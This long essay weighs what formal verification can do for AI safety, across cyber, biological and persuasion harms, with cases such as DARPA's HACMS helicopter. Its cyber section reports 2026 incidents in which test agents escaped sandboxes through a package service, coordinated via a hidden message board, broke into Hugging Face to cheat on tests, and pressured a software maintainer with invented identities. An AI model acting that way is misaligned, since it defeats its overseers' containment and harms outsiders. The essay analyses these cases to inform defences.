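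Defenders of testing can reply that a proof about the wrong model gives no more assurance than a good test. Suppose a proof shows that the probability of harm is below one in a billion if the model of the user is right, but there is a 5 per cent chance that the model is badly wrong. We can then conclude only that the probability of harm is below about 5 per cent. A test also depends on an assumption, that future conversations will resemble the sample. A proof gives far more assurance than a test when there is little doubt about the model, as in a warehouse. In a conversation the doubt is so large that a proof adds almost nothing, while a test with real people at least includes the things about them that nobody can write down.

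The reply is weaker against attackers who adapt, because a proof about an agent's permissions also holds for attacks that nobody has tried.

For advice, the strongest evidence would come from a randomized trial, which doesn't require a model of how people respond to advice. Researchers could give volunteers who are thinking of quitting their jobs one of two versions of an assistant, then ask them a year later whether they regret their decision. Detecting a fall in regret from 20 to 18 per cent would take about 6,000 people in each group. The result would be an average, so it would not establish what any one person should do. The company would probably have replaced both versions long before the answers came in.

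## Are the most dangerous uses the ones that cannot be verified?

An AI that helps someone make a virus or shut down a hospital's computers could harm thousands of people at once, while bad advice about a job harms one person at a time. Provable safety may therefore seem to fail where it matters most, because a dangerous person would ask for such help in an open conversation, which nobody can verify.

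But instead of covering the conversation, a guarantee can cover a later step that the harm depends on. A pharmacist who locks up the morphine protects people from a poisoner, whatever the poisoner has read. Whether such a step exists, and whether anyone can build a verified barrier there, depends on how the harm reaches people. Some harms do so through computer systems, some through physical or biological processes, and some directly through what people believe and feel.

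### Through computer systems

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Nobody had told them to attack it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were taking a test of hacking skill. Each ran in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that had no internet access of its own but could connect to an internal service for installing software. The agents found previously unknown flaws in this service and used it to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet, where they looked for ways to cheat on the test.

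The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories and read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Greenblatt (2026), who investigated the incident with colleagues at Redwood Research and METR, estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and that 700 of them joined the attack.

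Some of the failures were in containment, configuration and permissions, which formal methods address. The sandboxes did not contain the agents. The software service had internet access only to fetch packages, but the agents got it to send other requests for them. At OpenAI and Hugging Face, access to one system gave them credentials for others. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox, but a proof might have exposed flaws that the tests missed.

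A proof about the sandbox alone, however, would have assumed that the software service worked as intended, so it could have been valid while the agents got out through the service. Verifying the service as well would have been much harder, since another company makes it. OpenAI could have removed the service from the sandbox without proving anything, but then the agents could not have installed the packages they needed. No proof about a company's software can stop its users from leaving their login details exposed on the internet, which is how the agents first got into Hugging Face accounts.

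Other failures had little to do with software. An internal team noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and Axios reports that the staff on call decided the test could continue. In training, some agents had received rewards after getting round the limits of their tools. The test made this worse because it included 198 tasks, out of 898, that OpenAI found none of its models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had also left off safeguards that it uses in its products. When it later repeated the test with ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software, the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100.

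Later the same month, agents at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) acted against outsiders without escaping from a sandbox. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm but concluded that several attempts had come close to succeeding, and that human vigilance, not a technical barrier, had stopped them.

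AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It had also set up some tasks incorrectly, so that the instructions implied there was no permitted solution. This doesn't fully explain what happened, because some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed. AISI also can't say when, or whether, the agents distinguished real people from characters in an exercise.

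According to OpenAI, the instructions named the simulated networks that the agents could attack and listed some systems as out of scope. The software enforced a much wider boundary. A verified sandbox would have made no difference, because the agents never had to break out of it. Proof could have helped only if somebody had first written a narrower policy, such as a list of permitted internet addresses, and AISI is now building such finer controls. Even a list would leave a gap, because these agents did much of their damage through GitHub, which programmers need for ordinary work.

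Neither organisation shows that a proof would have prevented its incident, and neither lists formal proof among its remedies. The closest evidence comes from a different case, in which Anthropic asked its Claude Mythos model to escape from a sandbox. A later paper on containment argues that the publicly reported escape fits a known type of arithmetic error, which formal analysis could have found before anyone used the software. This is plausible but not established, because the argument relies on assumptions about the flaw.

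In September AISI reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models. It did so in 29.2 per cent of runs with its filters off, against 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). People can also use such skills deliberately. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step break-in to a company's network in two of ten attempts.

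Dalrymple nevertheless told The Cognitive Revolution that cyber attack is fundamentally defendable, "unlike any other kind of attack". One good reason to agree is that an attack on a program needs a flaw in the program or in something it relies on. Defenders can rewrite a program, and a proof can rule out whole classes of flaw, whereas nobody can rewrite the human immune system. Verified software is therefore a serious defence, but it protects only the part of an attack's route that runs through software. The agent at AISI was trying to get code accepted by a person with the authority to accept it, and a verified program cannot detect whether somebody has deceived the maintainer who approves a change.

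### Through biology

A person has to do the laboratory work to produce a virus, so the danger from chatbots depends partly on how much they help people who lack the skill. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial with 153 novices. One group could use AI models and the other had only the internet. Both groups attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble part of the work of producing a virus.

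Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of tasks, which was the main outcome, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). With so few successes, the trial would have missed even a doubling of the success rate more often than not. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. In a combined analysis added afterwards, the team estimated that people did about 1.4 times as well on a typical task with AI, with a plausible range from 0.74 (AI makes people worse) to 2.62.

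This is good evidence that AI in mid-2025 did not turn novices into competent virologists. It is weaker evidence about the models of late 2026, or about people who already have training. In its *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for helping to create novel biological or chemical weapons. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares models with PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols, but a good protocol does not guarantee a successful experiment. The novices' trial is useful because it measured what people could do at the bench.

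A company cannot prove that its assistant will never give useful help to a person with bad intentions, because each question may look like ordinary coursework. But anyone who wants to build a virus from a genetic sequence needs the DNA, and synthesisers, the machines that make DNA to order, could be designed not to make dangerous sequences. In *Provably Safe Systems*, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro (2023) proposed requiring a synthesiser to verify that a sequence is safe for humans before making it. If this check worked, it would block dangerous sequences regardless of what an AI had told the customer.

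In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the software-testing specialist Zac Hatfield-Dodds objected that this would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". He pointed out that scientists don't know what all the DNA in humans does, and he put the unknown share of the RNA at about 40 per cent. The verifier would also need quantum chemistry far beyond what is now possible.

Andrew Dickson, another critic, made a similar argument with numbers. To predict exactly what a new virus does to a person, he wrote, one would have to simulate the virus and the whole body over several years. In 2022 a leading group simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately simple cell of about two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them more complicated. Simulating a body would also require a detailed description of it to start from. When scientists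 at Google mapped one-millionth of a human brain, the work took years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data, which would fill more than a thousand ordinary laptops.

Ammann replied that only an exact prediction requires this, and a guarantee needs much less. Showing that a virus cannot infect a patient does not require knowing how often the patient will cough. A virus has to get into human cells, so she proposes comparing each of the virus's proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells. For each pair, a model of a tiny patch of the cell's surface would determine whether the viral protein could help the virus to enter. If no pair allows entry, the virus passes. A virus with 10 proteins and a cell surface with 3,000 kinds of protein would give 30,000 pairs to check, which is a lot of work but far less than simulating a body.

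This is a sound overapproximation, like the warehouse model. It would reject many harmless sequences, and Ammann acknowledges that it would block some useful gene therapies. She would therefore add a second stage, in which scientists would look for an antibody to neutralise each fragment that might help a virus enter cells. The synthesiser would refuse only the fragments for which scientists found no antibody. Public-health agencies would keep the antibodies ready and watch for the threats they match. She says this is beyond present capabilities.

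Her reply answers Dickson's demand for a simulated body, but it doesn't fully answer Hatfield-Dodds. To approve a sequence, the verifier has to prove that two proteins cannot interact. Failing to find an interaction in a laboratory test or a computer model does not prove this, and a model cautious enough to be sound might reject almost every sequence. The test is also narrower than "safe for humans". It covers only viruses that infect people, so it leaves out toxins and crop diseases, and because it checks single pairs, it could miss proteins that work only in combination. Each of these would need a separate model.

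A reader of Dickson's essay complained that he had chosen an impossibly ambitious version of the proposal and suggested a narrower one, a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Dickson had grounds for his reading, because Dalrymple and colleagues, as he quotes them, want a proof for any specific sequence that the risk of harmful use stays below a cautious limit. The narrower version is much easier. If "certain pathogens" means a list, the problem is one of software rather than biology, since a program can compare an order with a list exactly and a team can prove with present methods that it does so. But that guarantee doesn't cover unlisted pathogens, where a very capable AI would add most to the danger.

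Dickson also asked how a buyer could know that their machine matches the one described in the proof, with no manufacturing defect or hidden back door. Ammann suggests cryptographic methods that tie a proof to a particular system, but concedes that these depend on nobody having tampered with the hardware. A verified barrier also works only if every supplier has one, because a determined customer whose order is refused by one synthesiser will look for another that accepts it.

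Dalrymple instead proposes having AI run factories that make masks and equipment for keeping contaminated air out of buildings, and verifying only that each factory makes what it should. He considers biological attack harder to defend against than cyber attack but not impossible, because people can still be physically separated from air that carries a pathogen. Inspectors would check that the robots can make masks and cannot make drones, which is much easier to specify than whether a genetic sequence is a virus. The guarantee would hold whatever pathogen appeared, but it would not prevent an attack, and its benefit depends on people receiving the masks and wearing them.

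### Through beliefs and feelings

Persuasion needs only a reader, not a server or laboratory. In a June 2026 preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues at AISI and Oxford found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. Donations are stronger evidence of persuasion than questionnaire answers because donors give up their own money. But the ratio alone does not show how many people an AI can persuade. If a canvasser persuaded one extra person in 100 to give, an AI with three times the effect would persuade three.

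*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), an earlier and much larger study, helps explain where the effect comes from. Nearly 77,000 people talked with 19 models about 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade raised its effect by up to 51 per cent, and instructing it to use a particular strategy raised it by up to 27 per cent. Tailoring the argument to the individual had a smaller effect. The most effective models overwhelmed people with facts and claims, and the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

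This suggests a partial remedy, since a filter that removes false claims would also remove some of the persuasive force. Conformal prediction could limit how often a false claim gets through, as long as the mix of questions stays the same, but it would not limit persuasion by true statements. Dickson notes that a genuine photograph can mislead when shown out of context, and that whoever writes a model cannot know in advance whether a reply will end up in a private email, on social media or in a political speech. The model would therefore have to include every possible audience.

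Emotional harm is even harder to measure, because it builds up slowly and the people who use AI most may already differ from others. The best experiment so far is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The team randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks, by text or with one of two voices, and for different kinds of conversation. The differences between the groups were mostly small and depended on how much people used the chatbot. In every group, people who used it more each day tended to report more loneliness, more emotional dependence and less contact with other people. But the participants decided how long to spend, so lonely people may have chosen to talk to the chatbot more.

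Evidence on flattery is stronger because it includes controlled experiments. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the flattering replies as better and trusted the model more. A company that trains a model on users' ratings would therefore tend to reinforce this harmful flattery. The experiments measured what people intended to do, not whether they later lost a friend.

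Serious cases are a small share of use but numerous. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It had 800 million weekly users then, so that is about 1.2 million people a week. The same percentage showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07 per cent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. These figures do not show that ChatGPT caused any of this, since many people in distress will turn to whatever is available late at night.

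OpenAI also reported that, in a set of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, a revised version of GPT-5 replied as the company's guidelines require 91 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for the previous version. The clinicians who judged the replies agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. This is an example of the specification problem in a domain where people have thought hard about the right answer. If trained experts disagree about roughly a quarter of the replies, a verifier has no agreed rule to apply.

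*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated method to examine 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the assistant might be distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases made up fewer than one conversation in 1,000. They included replies that confirmed a user's belief in a conspiracy against them, and personal messages that users seemed to send exactly as the assistant had written them. The rates were higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and users gave better ratings to conversations with more potential for harm. The researchers could see only the conversations, so they measured the potential for harm and not what happened afterwards.

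A verified barrier cannot block harm on this route, because once the reply appears on the screen, the next step happens in the reader's mind rather than in a synthesiser or server. A company can prove things only about the software around the conversation. It could prove that its app ends every session after an hour, or that it displays a helpline number whenever a classifier reports a risk of suicide, but not that the classifier will detect the risk or that the person will call.

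### Frequent harms and catastrophes

The conversations in the most dangerous uses therefore cannot be verified, but some of the routes from a conversation to a disaster can be. For computer systems, barriers with proofs already exist on a small scale, and the incidents of 2026 happened partly because nobody had built adequate barriers. For biology, it is feasible to prove that a synthesiser refuses listed pathogens, but proving that it refuses every dangerous one is still a research proposal. For persuasion and emotional harm, no such barrier is in sight.

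Most of the unverifiable harm is also frequent and reaches people one at a time. How it compares with rare catastrophes depends on numbers that nobody has. If poor replies lead to one extra death for every 100,000 of the 1.2 million people a week in OpenAI's estimate, they cause about 620 deaths a year. If AI also adds a one-in-10,000 chance each year of a pandemic that kills ten million people, the expected toll from that is 1,000 deaths a year. Halving the pandemic probability would reverse the order, and neither probability is known to within a factor of two.

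The two kinds of harm call for different evidence, however. If a harm happens every week, a company can compare two versions of its assistant to see whether fewer people come to harm, provided it can find a way to follow them after the chat ends. This doesn't work for engineered pandemics, because tests cannot reveal a yearly risk of one in 10,000 until long after it matters. A proof about a narrow step, such as what a synthesiser will make, is most useful for risks like these.

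Persuasion can also lead to harm on the less frequent side of this division. Many barriers have a person who can open them, such as the maintainer who accepts code or the technician who can override a synthesiser's refusal. An AI that persuades better than a professional canvasser could try to persuade that person and, if it succeeded, cause harm through computers or biology. Designers can reduce the risk by requiring several people to approve an override, or by allowing no overrides. But a system that nobody can override is dangerous if its specification is wrong.

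## What is provable safety worth if it covers a minority of use?

A proof about a bank's login software protects the bank's customers, including any who have never used AI, from an attacker whose AI nobody has verified. The number of conversations that proofs cover is therefore a poor measure of their value. Their value depends on how much harm they prevent, which depends partly on where people use them.

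### Constraining the AI or protecting its targets

Formally verified sandboxes, gatekeepers and boundaries around an agent's tools constrain the AI itself, limiting what a particular system can do, whatever it attempts. They work only if the people who run the system install them, and anyone who downloads an openly available model can leave them out.

A proof can also protect a system that an AI might attack, such as a hospital's records system or a dam's control software. The proof covers every message the system could receive, so it holds whether the sender is a person, a well-behaved assistant or a hostile AI. It doesn't require a model of conversation, and it holds even if no AI has a safety guarantee.

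Modelling a target is also easier than modelling everything an attacker could affect, as a commenter argued in an online debate with Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the 2024 paper on guaranteed-safe AI. Proving that a program will never send a series of innocent-looking requests that trigger an unknown bug in an old database server would require a model of every server the program might reach, including its bugs. To prove that one server is safe from such requests, its owner needs a model of that server alone. The commenter thought foreseeable techniques could produce proofs about a single server, but knew of no technique for proving the program safe.

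However, this approach only works on targets that somebody can redesign, so it doesn't protect people from persuasion. Each proof also covers only certain properties of one target. A water company could have provably secure pumps and still lose its staff's bank details through the payroll system.

ARIA turned towards protecting targets after it concluded that an agreement on gatekeepers was unlikely. The verified firewall that Dalrymple proposed would guard connections in power grids, water systems and air traffic control. According to ARIA, these connections once ran on dedicated wires but now use the internet.

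### A helicopter under attack

The best evidence that such protection works comes from High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme of the American military research agency DARPA. Researchers rebuilt the software of several vehicles, and a "Red Team" of professional hackers attacked the vehicles before and after the change.

The Red Team first had six weeks with the original vehicles, their documentation and their source code, and found serious vulnerabilities in all of them. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how the team took over a small quadcopter in flight by telling it to ignore its operator, crashing the operator's computer and sending their own commands. The other aircraft was Boeing's Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without pilots. By 2013 the Red Team could have crashed it or sent it anywhere, according to *Formally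 Verified Software in the Real World*, an account by the team behind the seL4 microkernel.

According to DARPA's *HACMS*, the researchers rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code. They proved that the new software is memory-safe, which rules out many common attacks, and that it ignores any malformed or improperly authenticated message. They also proved that the motor controller eventually acts on every valid message that reaches the quadcopter, though an attacker could still jam the radio. The Red Team spent another six weeks on the new version and could not break in.

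Boeing's own engineers did most of the work on the helicopter. Its mission computer, which handles communication and camera-based navigation, originally ran everything as a single program on Linux. The engineers moved this program into a virtual machine (a simulated computer) on top of seL4. That step alone added no security, but it let them split the program into separate parts. They left the camera software, with its bugs, in a virtual machine and rewrote the more critical parts, including the one that checks whether commands really come from the ground station.

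seL4 keeps these parts separate by means of capabilities, which are tokens that give a component the right to use one particular thing, such as a block of memory or a message channel. Its developers have proved that no component can ever gain more rights than the system's policy allows, or change data that the policy does not let it change. An attacker who controls the camera can therefore send false data to the mission software, which checks it, but cannot reach the flight controls.

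For the final test, the engineers gave the Red Team full control of the camera's virtual machine. In February 2017, the team attacked the helicopter from there while it flew with people on board. They also attacked it through a virus on a USB stick that someone had plugged in during maintenance. The attack compromised some subsystems but did not affect the safety of the flight.

The result is impressive, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the proofs. The original quadcopter had almost no security, and the researchers gave it authentication and a safer programming language at the same time. Nobody attacked a version with the same redesign and no proofs. The proofs probably mattered most in the flight test, where the engineers deliberately let the attackers in and relied on seL4 to contain them.

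The programme also assumed that the hardware worked correctly and that attackers had no physical access. Gernot (2021) announced on the seL4 mailing list that hackers at the DEF CON conference had failed to break into the quadcopter in August 2021, and DARPA reports that nobody has succeeded since the programme ended. But *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) describes a type of attack that threatens systems that rely on either the HACMS approach or runtime monitoring alone. The HACMS approach is also limited to properties that separating components can enforce. It can stop a camera from steering a helicopter, but it can't establish that an authorised command is sensible.

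### Proof against a stronger opponent

Better AI could make this kind of protection more valuable. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that only proof can withstand a sufficiently powerful adversary. They start from Gödel's completeness theorem, which implies that any statement true in every situation that fits a set of axioms can be proved from them. Because a computer has a finite number of states, if no proof exists that it is safe, some sequence of events must make it unsafe. A sufficiently powerful AI may well find that sequence, and a malicious one would use it.

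The argument is sound except for its assumption that the AI can find the flaw. If no proof of safety exists for a fully described digital system, the system does have a flaw, although a proof may exist that nobody has found. But some flaws are practically impossible to find. If a secret 128-bit key protects a door, the claim that no outsider can ever open it is strictly false, because somebody might guess the key. Trying every key at a billion billion guesses a second would take about 11 trillion years. Cryptographers rely on such limits every day, usually without a proof that no quicker method exists.

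Ordinary software bugs are different because skilled people find them regularly, and AI is making them easier to find. Tegmark and Omohundro's conclusion is convincing for these bugs.

Checking a proof requires no trust in whoever produced it, so a power company could buy control software from a supplier it distrusts and run the proof checker itself. Rival governments could do the same. If the supplier sent a test report instead, the company would have to trust the testers or repeat the tests.

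The company would still need to know whether the proof describes the product it received, a question Andrew Dickson raised about DNA synthesisers. Ammann lists this among the unsolved problems in ARIA's plan, along with how suppliers can prove something without revealing their code. Both sides must also agree on the specification, which may be harder between rivals than checking the proof.

### What verified software cannot replace

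Zac Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to write verified software, but in *Formal Verification is Overrated* he denies that this can substitute for work on the safety of AI itself. He doesn't think explicit software, meaning programs written out as code, will beat machine learning at what machine learning does best. People will therefore keep using neural networks for those tasks, and somebody will have to deal with the remaining risks.

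Tegmark and Omohundro hope to avoid this by converting neural networks into code. They argue that a network's strength is its ability to learn, and that ordinary software could carry out a method just as well once the network has learned it. Another AI could extract the method and write a verified program that uses it. But they concede that AI may need human-level intelligence to put all its own knowledge into code. Even a successful conversion would not supply a specification for good advice, so Hatfield-Dodds is right about conversation.

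His objection is much weaker when proofs protect targets. On the helicopter, verified software only had to keep the image-recognition software away from the controls, so it did not need to recognise anything in a picture itself. A hospital could similarly use an unverified network to read X-rays while verified software prevents that network from altering prescriptions.

Hatfield-Dodds also argues against the idea that people could avoid dangerous agents by building only tools, which answer questions and take no actions. He says the only difference between a tool and an agent is "a trivial for-loop" (an instruction to repeat something). A user can ask a tool which action would be best for a robot and have it write the answer as commands. A short program then sends the commands to the robot, reports the result to the tool and repeats the question.

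Omohundro replied online that a powerful AI could be restricted to formal problems and return only solutions with proofs. A loop around such an AI can't make it pursue an arbitrary goal, since every answer has to satisfy a specification that people wrote. This answers the objection for a system that designs masks, but not for a general assistant, which accepts the robot question like any other. The reply also fails if people can run the model without the restriction, and Omohundro worried that models small enough for a phone might soon be able to do harm. A verified target is less exposed to this problem because its designers already assume an attacker who can try repeatedly.

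Dickson is sceptical about strong guarantees against any major AI threat in the near term. He argues that if proofs about the physical behaviour of drones were practical, people would already have produced some for their commercial value. He notes that engineers formally checked the landing software of the rover that reached Mars in 2021 for internal faults, but had no proof that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50 to about 40 per cent.

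Omohundro agreed with many of Dickson's specific points. He replied that engineers had rarely needed proofs because testing was good enough when they faced no determined adversary, but that both the need for proofs and AI's ability to write them were changing quickly. He also said that he and Tegmark mainly wanted mundane things, such as software without security holes. AI has since become better at proving theorems, which supports his view that proofs are getting easier to produce. But that progress doesn't give us the missing models of viruses, bodies and minds, so Dickson's doubts about those threats still hold.

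### The fine print

Proofs can also make people feel safer than they are. Murray and van Oorschot (2018) report in *BP* that Google listed more than 8,300 pages mentioning seL4 alongside terms such as "unhackable" or "bug free", although the project explains that its proofs don't show this. They compare a proof's assumptions to the fine print of an insurance policy. Even Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week's work to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to teach it.

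A proof's assumptions can fail in ways nobody foresaw. The Spectre attack, made public in January 2018, exploited the way many processors predict upcoming instructions and start running them early. A proof that assumed a processor simply runs its instructions in order could have been valid and still missed the attack. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* warns that the project's secrecy proof does not cover timing channels, in which an attacker works out a secret from how long operations take. Researchers are extending the proofs to cover them, but Sison (2026) notes that some processors offer no way to close all these channels.

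Every method rests on assumptions, but those behind a proof are open to inspection, as Dalrymple and colleagues argued in defence of world models. The makers of the seL4 kernel list a few specific assumptions, for instance that the hardware works and that about 340 lines of low-level code are correct. A reviewer can concentrate on these instead of the whole kernel. Murray and van Oorschot acknowledge this benefit.

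That defence works for engineers who read the list, but the users of a general assistant won't read it, and a label such as "formally verified" could mislead them badly. If a company proved that its assistant can't read other users' files and then advertised the assistant as verified, some people would probably trust its medical advice because of the label.

Another worry is that formal verification diverts effort from other methods. Hatfield-Dodds would rather people modeled threats directly, by listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or wouldn't be a problem. People do some of this anyway when they write a specification, and Murray and van Oorschot note that the work of proving has often exposed vulnerabilities. Hatfield-Dodds still wants verification to be one of several methods, so the dispute is about how large a part it should play.

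### How much harm would remain?

Suppose a share *c* of the expected harm from AI comes through routes that proofs could guard, and proofs would prevent a fraction *e* of that share. The remaining harm is then 1 − *c* × *e* of the original amount, or 46 per cent if *c* is 0.6 and *e* is 0.9. All the numbers in this calculation are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones.

Some attackers will try another route when they find one closed. If a fraction *d* of the prevented harm reappears on unprotected routes, the remaining harm is 1 − *c* × *e* × (1 − *d*). If half of the prevented harm reappears, 73 per cent of the original harm remains. The table gives the percentage of harm remaining when *e* is 0.9.

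| Share of harm on routes that proofs could guard (*c*) | No harm moves | Half moves | Nine-tenths moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.0 | 95.5 | 99.1 |
| 0.3 | 73.0 | 86.5 | 97.3 |
| 0.6 | 46.0 | 73.0 | 94.6 |
| 0.9 | 19.0 | 59.5 | 91.9 |

The effectiveness of the proofs, *e*, matters least if it is already high. If *c* is 0.6 and half the prevented harm moves elsewhere, raising *e* from 0.9 to 1 lowers the remaining harm only from 73 to 70 per cent. The remaining harm depends mostly on *c* and *d*, which mathematicians can't determine by proving more theorems.

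The share *c* is a share of expected harm, not of use. About 9 per cent of the Australian chats had a formal criterion of success, but *c* could be much higher if most of the expected harm comes from attacks on computer systems, or lower if most of it comes from persuasion and bad advice.

The fraction *d* depends on whether someone is choosing the route to harm. Nobody chooses how an accident happens, so if a proof removes a programming error from a medicine pump, the error won't reappear somewhere else. But a thief who can't get into a bank's verified servers may instead phone a customer, using AI to imitate her son's voice. Even then, some harm disappears because the new route is often slower. HACMS concentrated on remote attacks for this reason. Fisher and colleagues point out that a remote attacker could hit many vehicles at once across a wide area, while physical attacks on the same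 scale would take more resources.

Proofs are most useful at a step that attackers can't easily avoid, and least useful on one of many equally good routes. If a bank verifies only its own servers, thieves may move on to another bank, but verifying the software that all the banks share would leave thieves with fewer targets.

The calculation can also include effort diverted from other safety work, such as alignment and monitoring. Suppose that this other work would halve every kind of harm if nobody worked on proofs. If verification drew away so many people that the other work prevented only 30 per cent, the harm left would be 0.7 times the figure in the table. With *c* at 0.6, that is 32 per cent if no harm moves, but 51 per cent if half the prevented harm moves, slightly worse than the 50 per cent left without proofs. Verification would have to take a great deal from other safety work to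 increase total harm, and many of its specialists might not have worked on alignment anyway.

### Who would pay for it?

Most customers of a general assistant want help with writing, advice and information. A guarantee that doesn't cover these uses gives a company little to advertise, and it can make the product worse. For example, CaMeL reduced the number of tasks GPT-5.5 completed. Companies will probably not offer such guarantees widely unless someone requires them to or makes it expensive not to.

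Guarantees that protect the targets of attacks are easier to sell because the buyer gets the benefit. A hospital that installs a verified firewall is safer whether or not other hospitals do the same. The seL4 team claims that developers can now build suitable systems for less than the cost of traditional testing, though this is its own assessment. Ammann notes that proof effort has historically grown steeply with system size, but she expects AI to change this.

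AI may also increase demand for proofs. Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line program for biologists, a job estimated to take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. Companies that receive code faster than their staff can review it have a commercial reason to want proofs. AI developers may want proofs too. ARIA expects these developers to train models on its tools, because a model can cheat a set of tests more easily than a proof checker.

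Developers have less incentive to constrain an AI because much of the benefit goes to other people. Suppose a proof costs £2 million and lowers the yearly chance of a £500 million accident from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. The expected saving is £4.5 million a year. If the developer is liable for the full cost of an accident, its expected savings cover the cost of the proof within six months. If it is liable for only a tenth, it saves £450,000 a year and needs more than four years to cover the cost, by which time it will probably have replaced the model several times.

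Tegmark and Omohundro want regulation to fill this gap. They compare it with medicines, which a company can't sell in the United States until it has satisfied the Food and Drug Administration that they are safe. Makers of powerful computer hardware would have to ensure that it runs only programs that come with a proof that they meet agreed standards. The rules would have to apply worldwide.

The comparison with medicines is imperfect because a company can run a trial for almost any drug but can't prove an assistant's advice safe. A rule requiring that proof would therefore ban general assistants. If the regulator accepted any formal guarantee instead, a company could prove something trivial, such as a limit on the length of replies. A workable rule would have to specify the system and the property, for instance by requiring proof that an agent with access to patients' records can't send them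 outside the hospital.

Liability doesn't require anyone to choose the property in advance, but it works only where people can trace the harm. In 2015 two researchers took control of a Jeep Cherokee on a highway, with a reporter at the wheel, and disabled its transmission. It was clear what had failed and who had made it, and the demonstration led to the recall of 1.4 million vehicles. If the woman who is thinking of resigning follows an assistant's advice and regrets it two years later, she will find it very hard to show that the advice was the cause. Liability would therefore encourage companies to prove things mainly about software failures and break-ins, which are also the harms that proofs can prevent.
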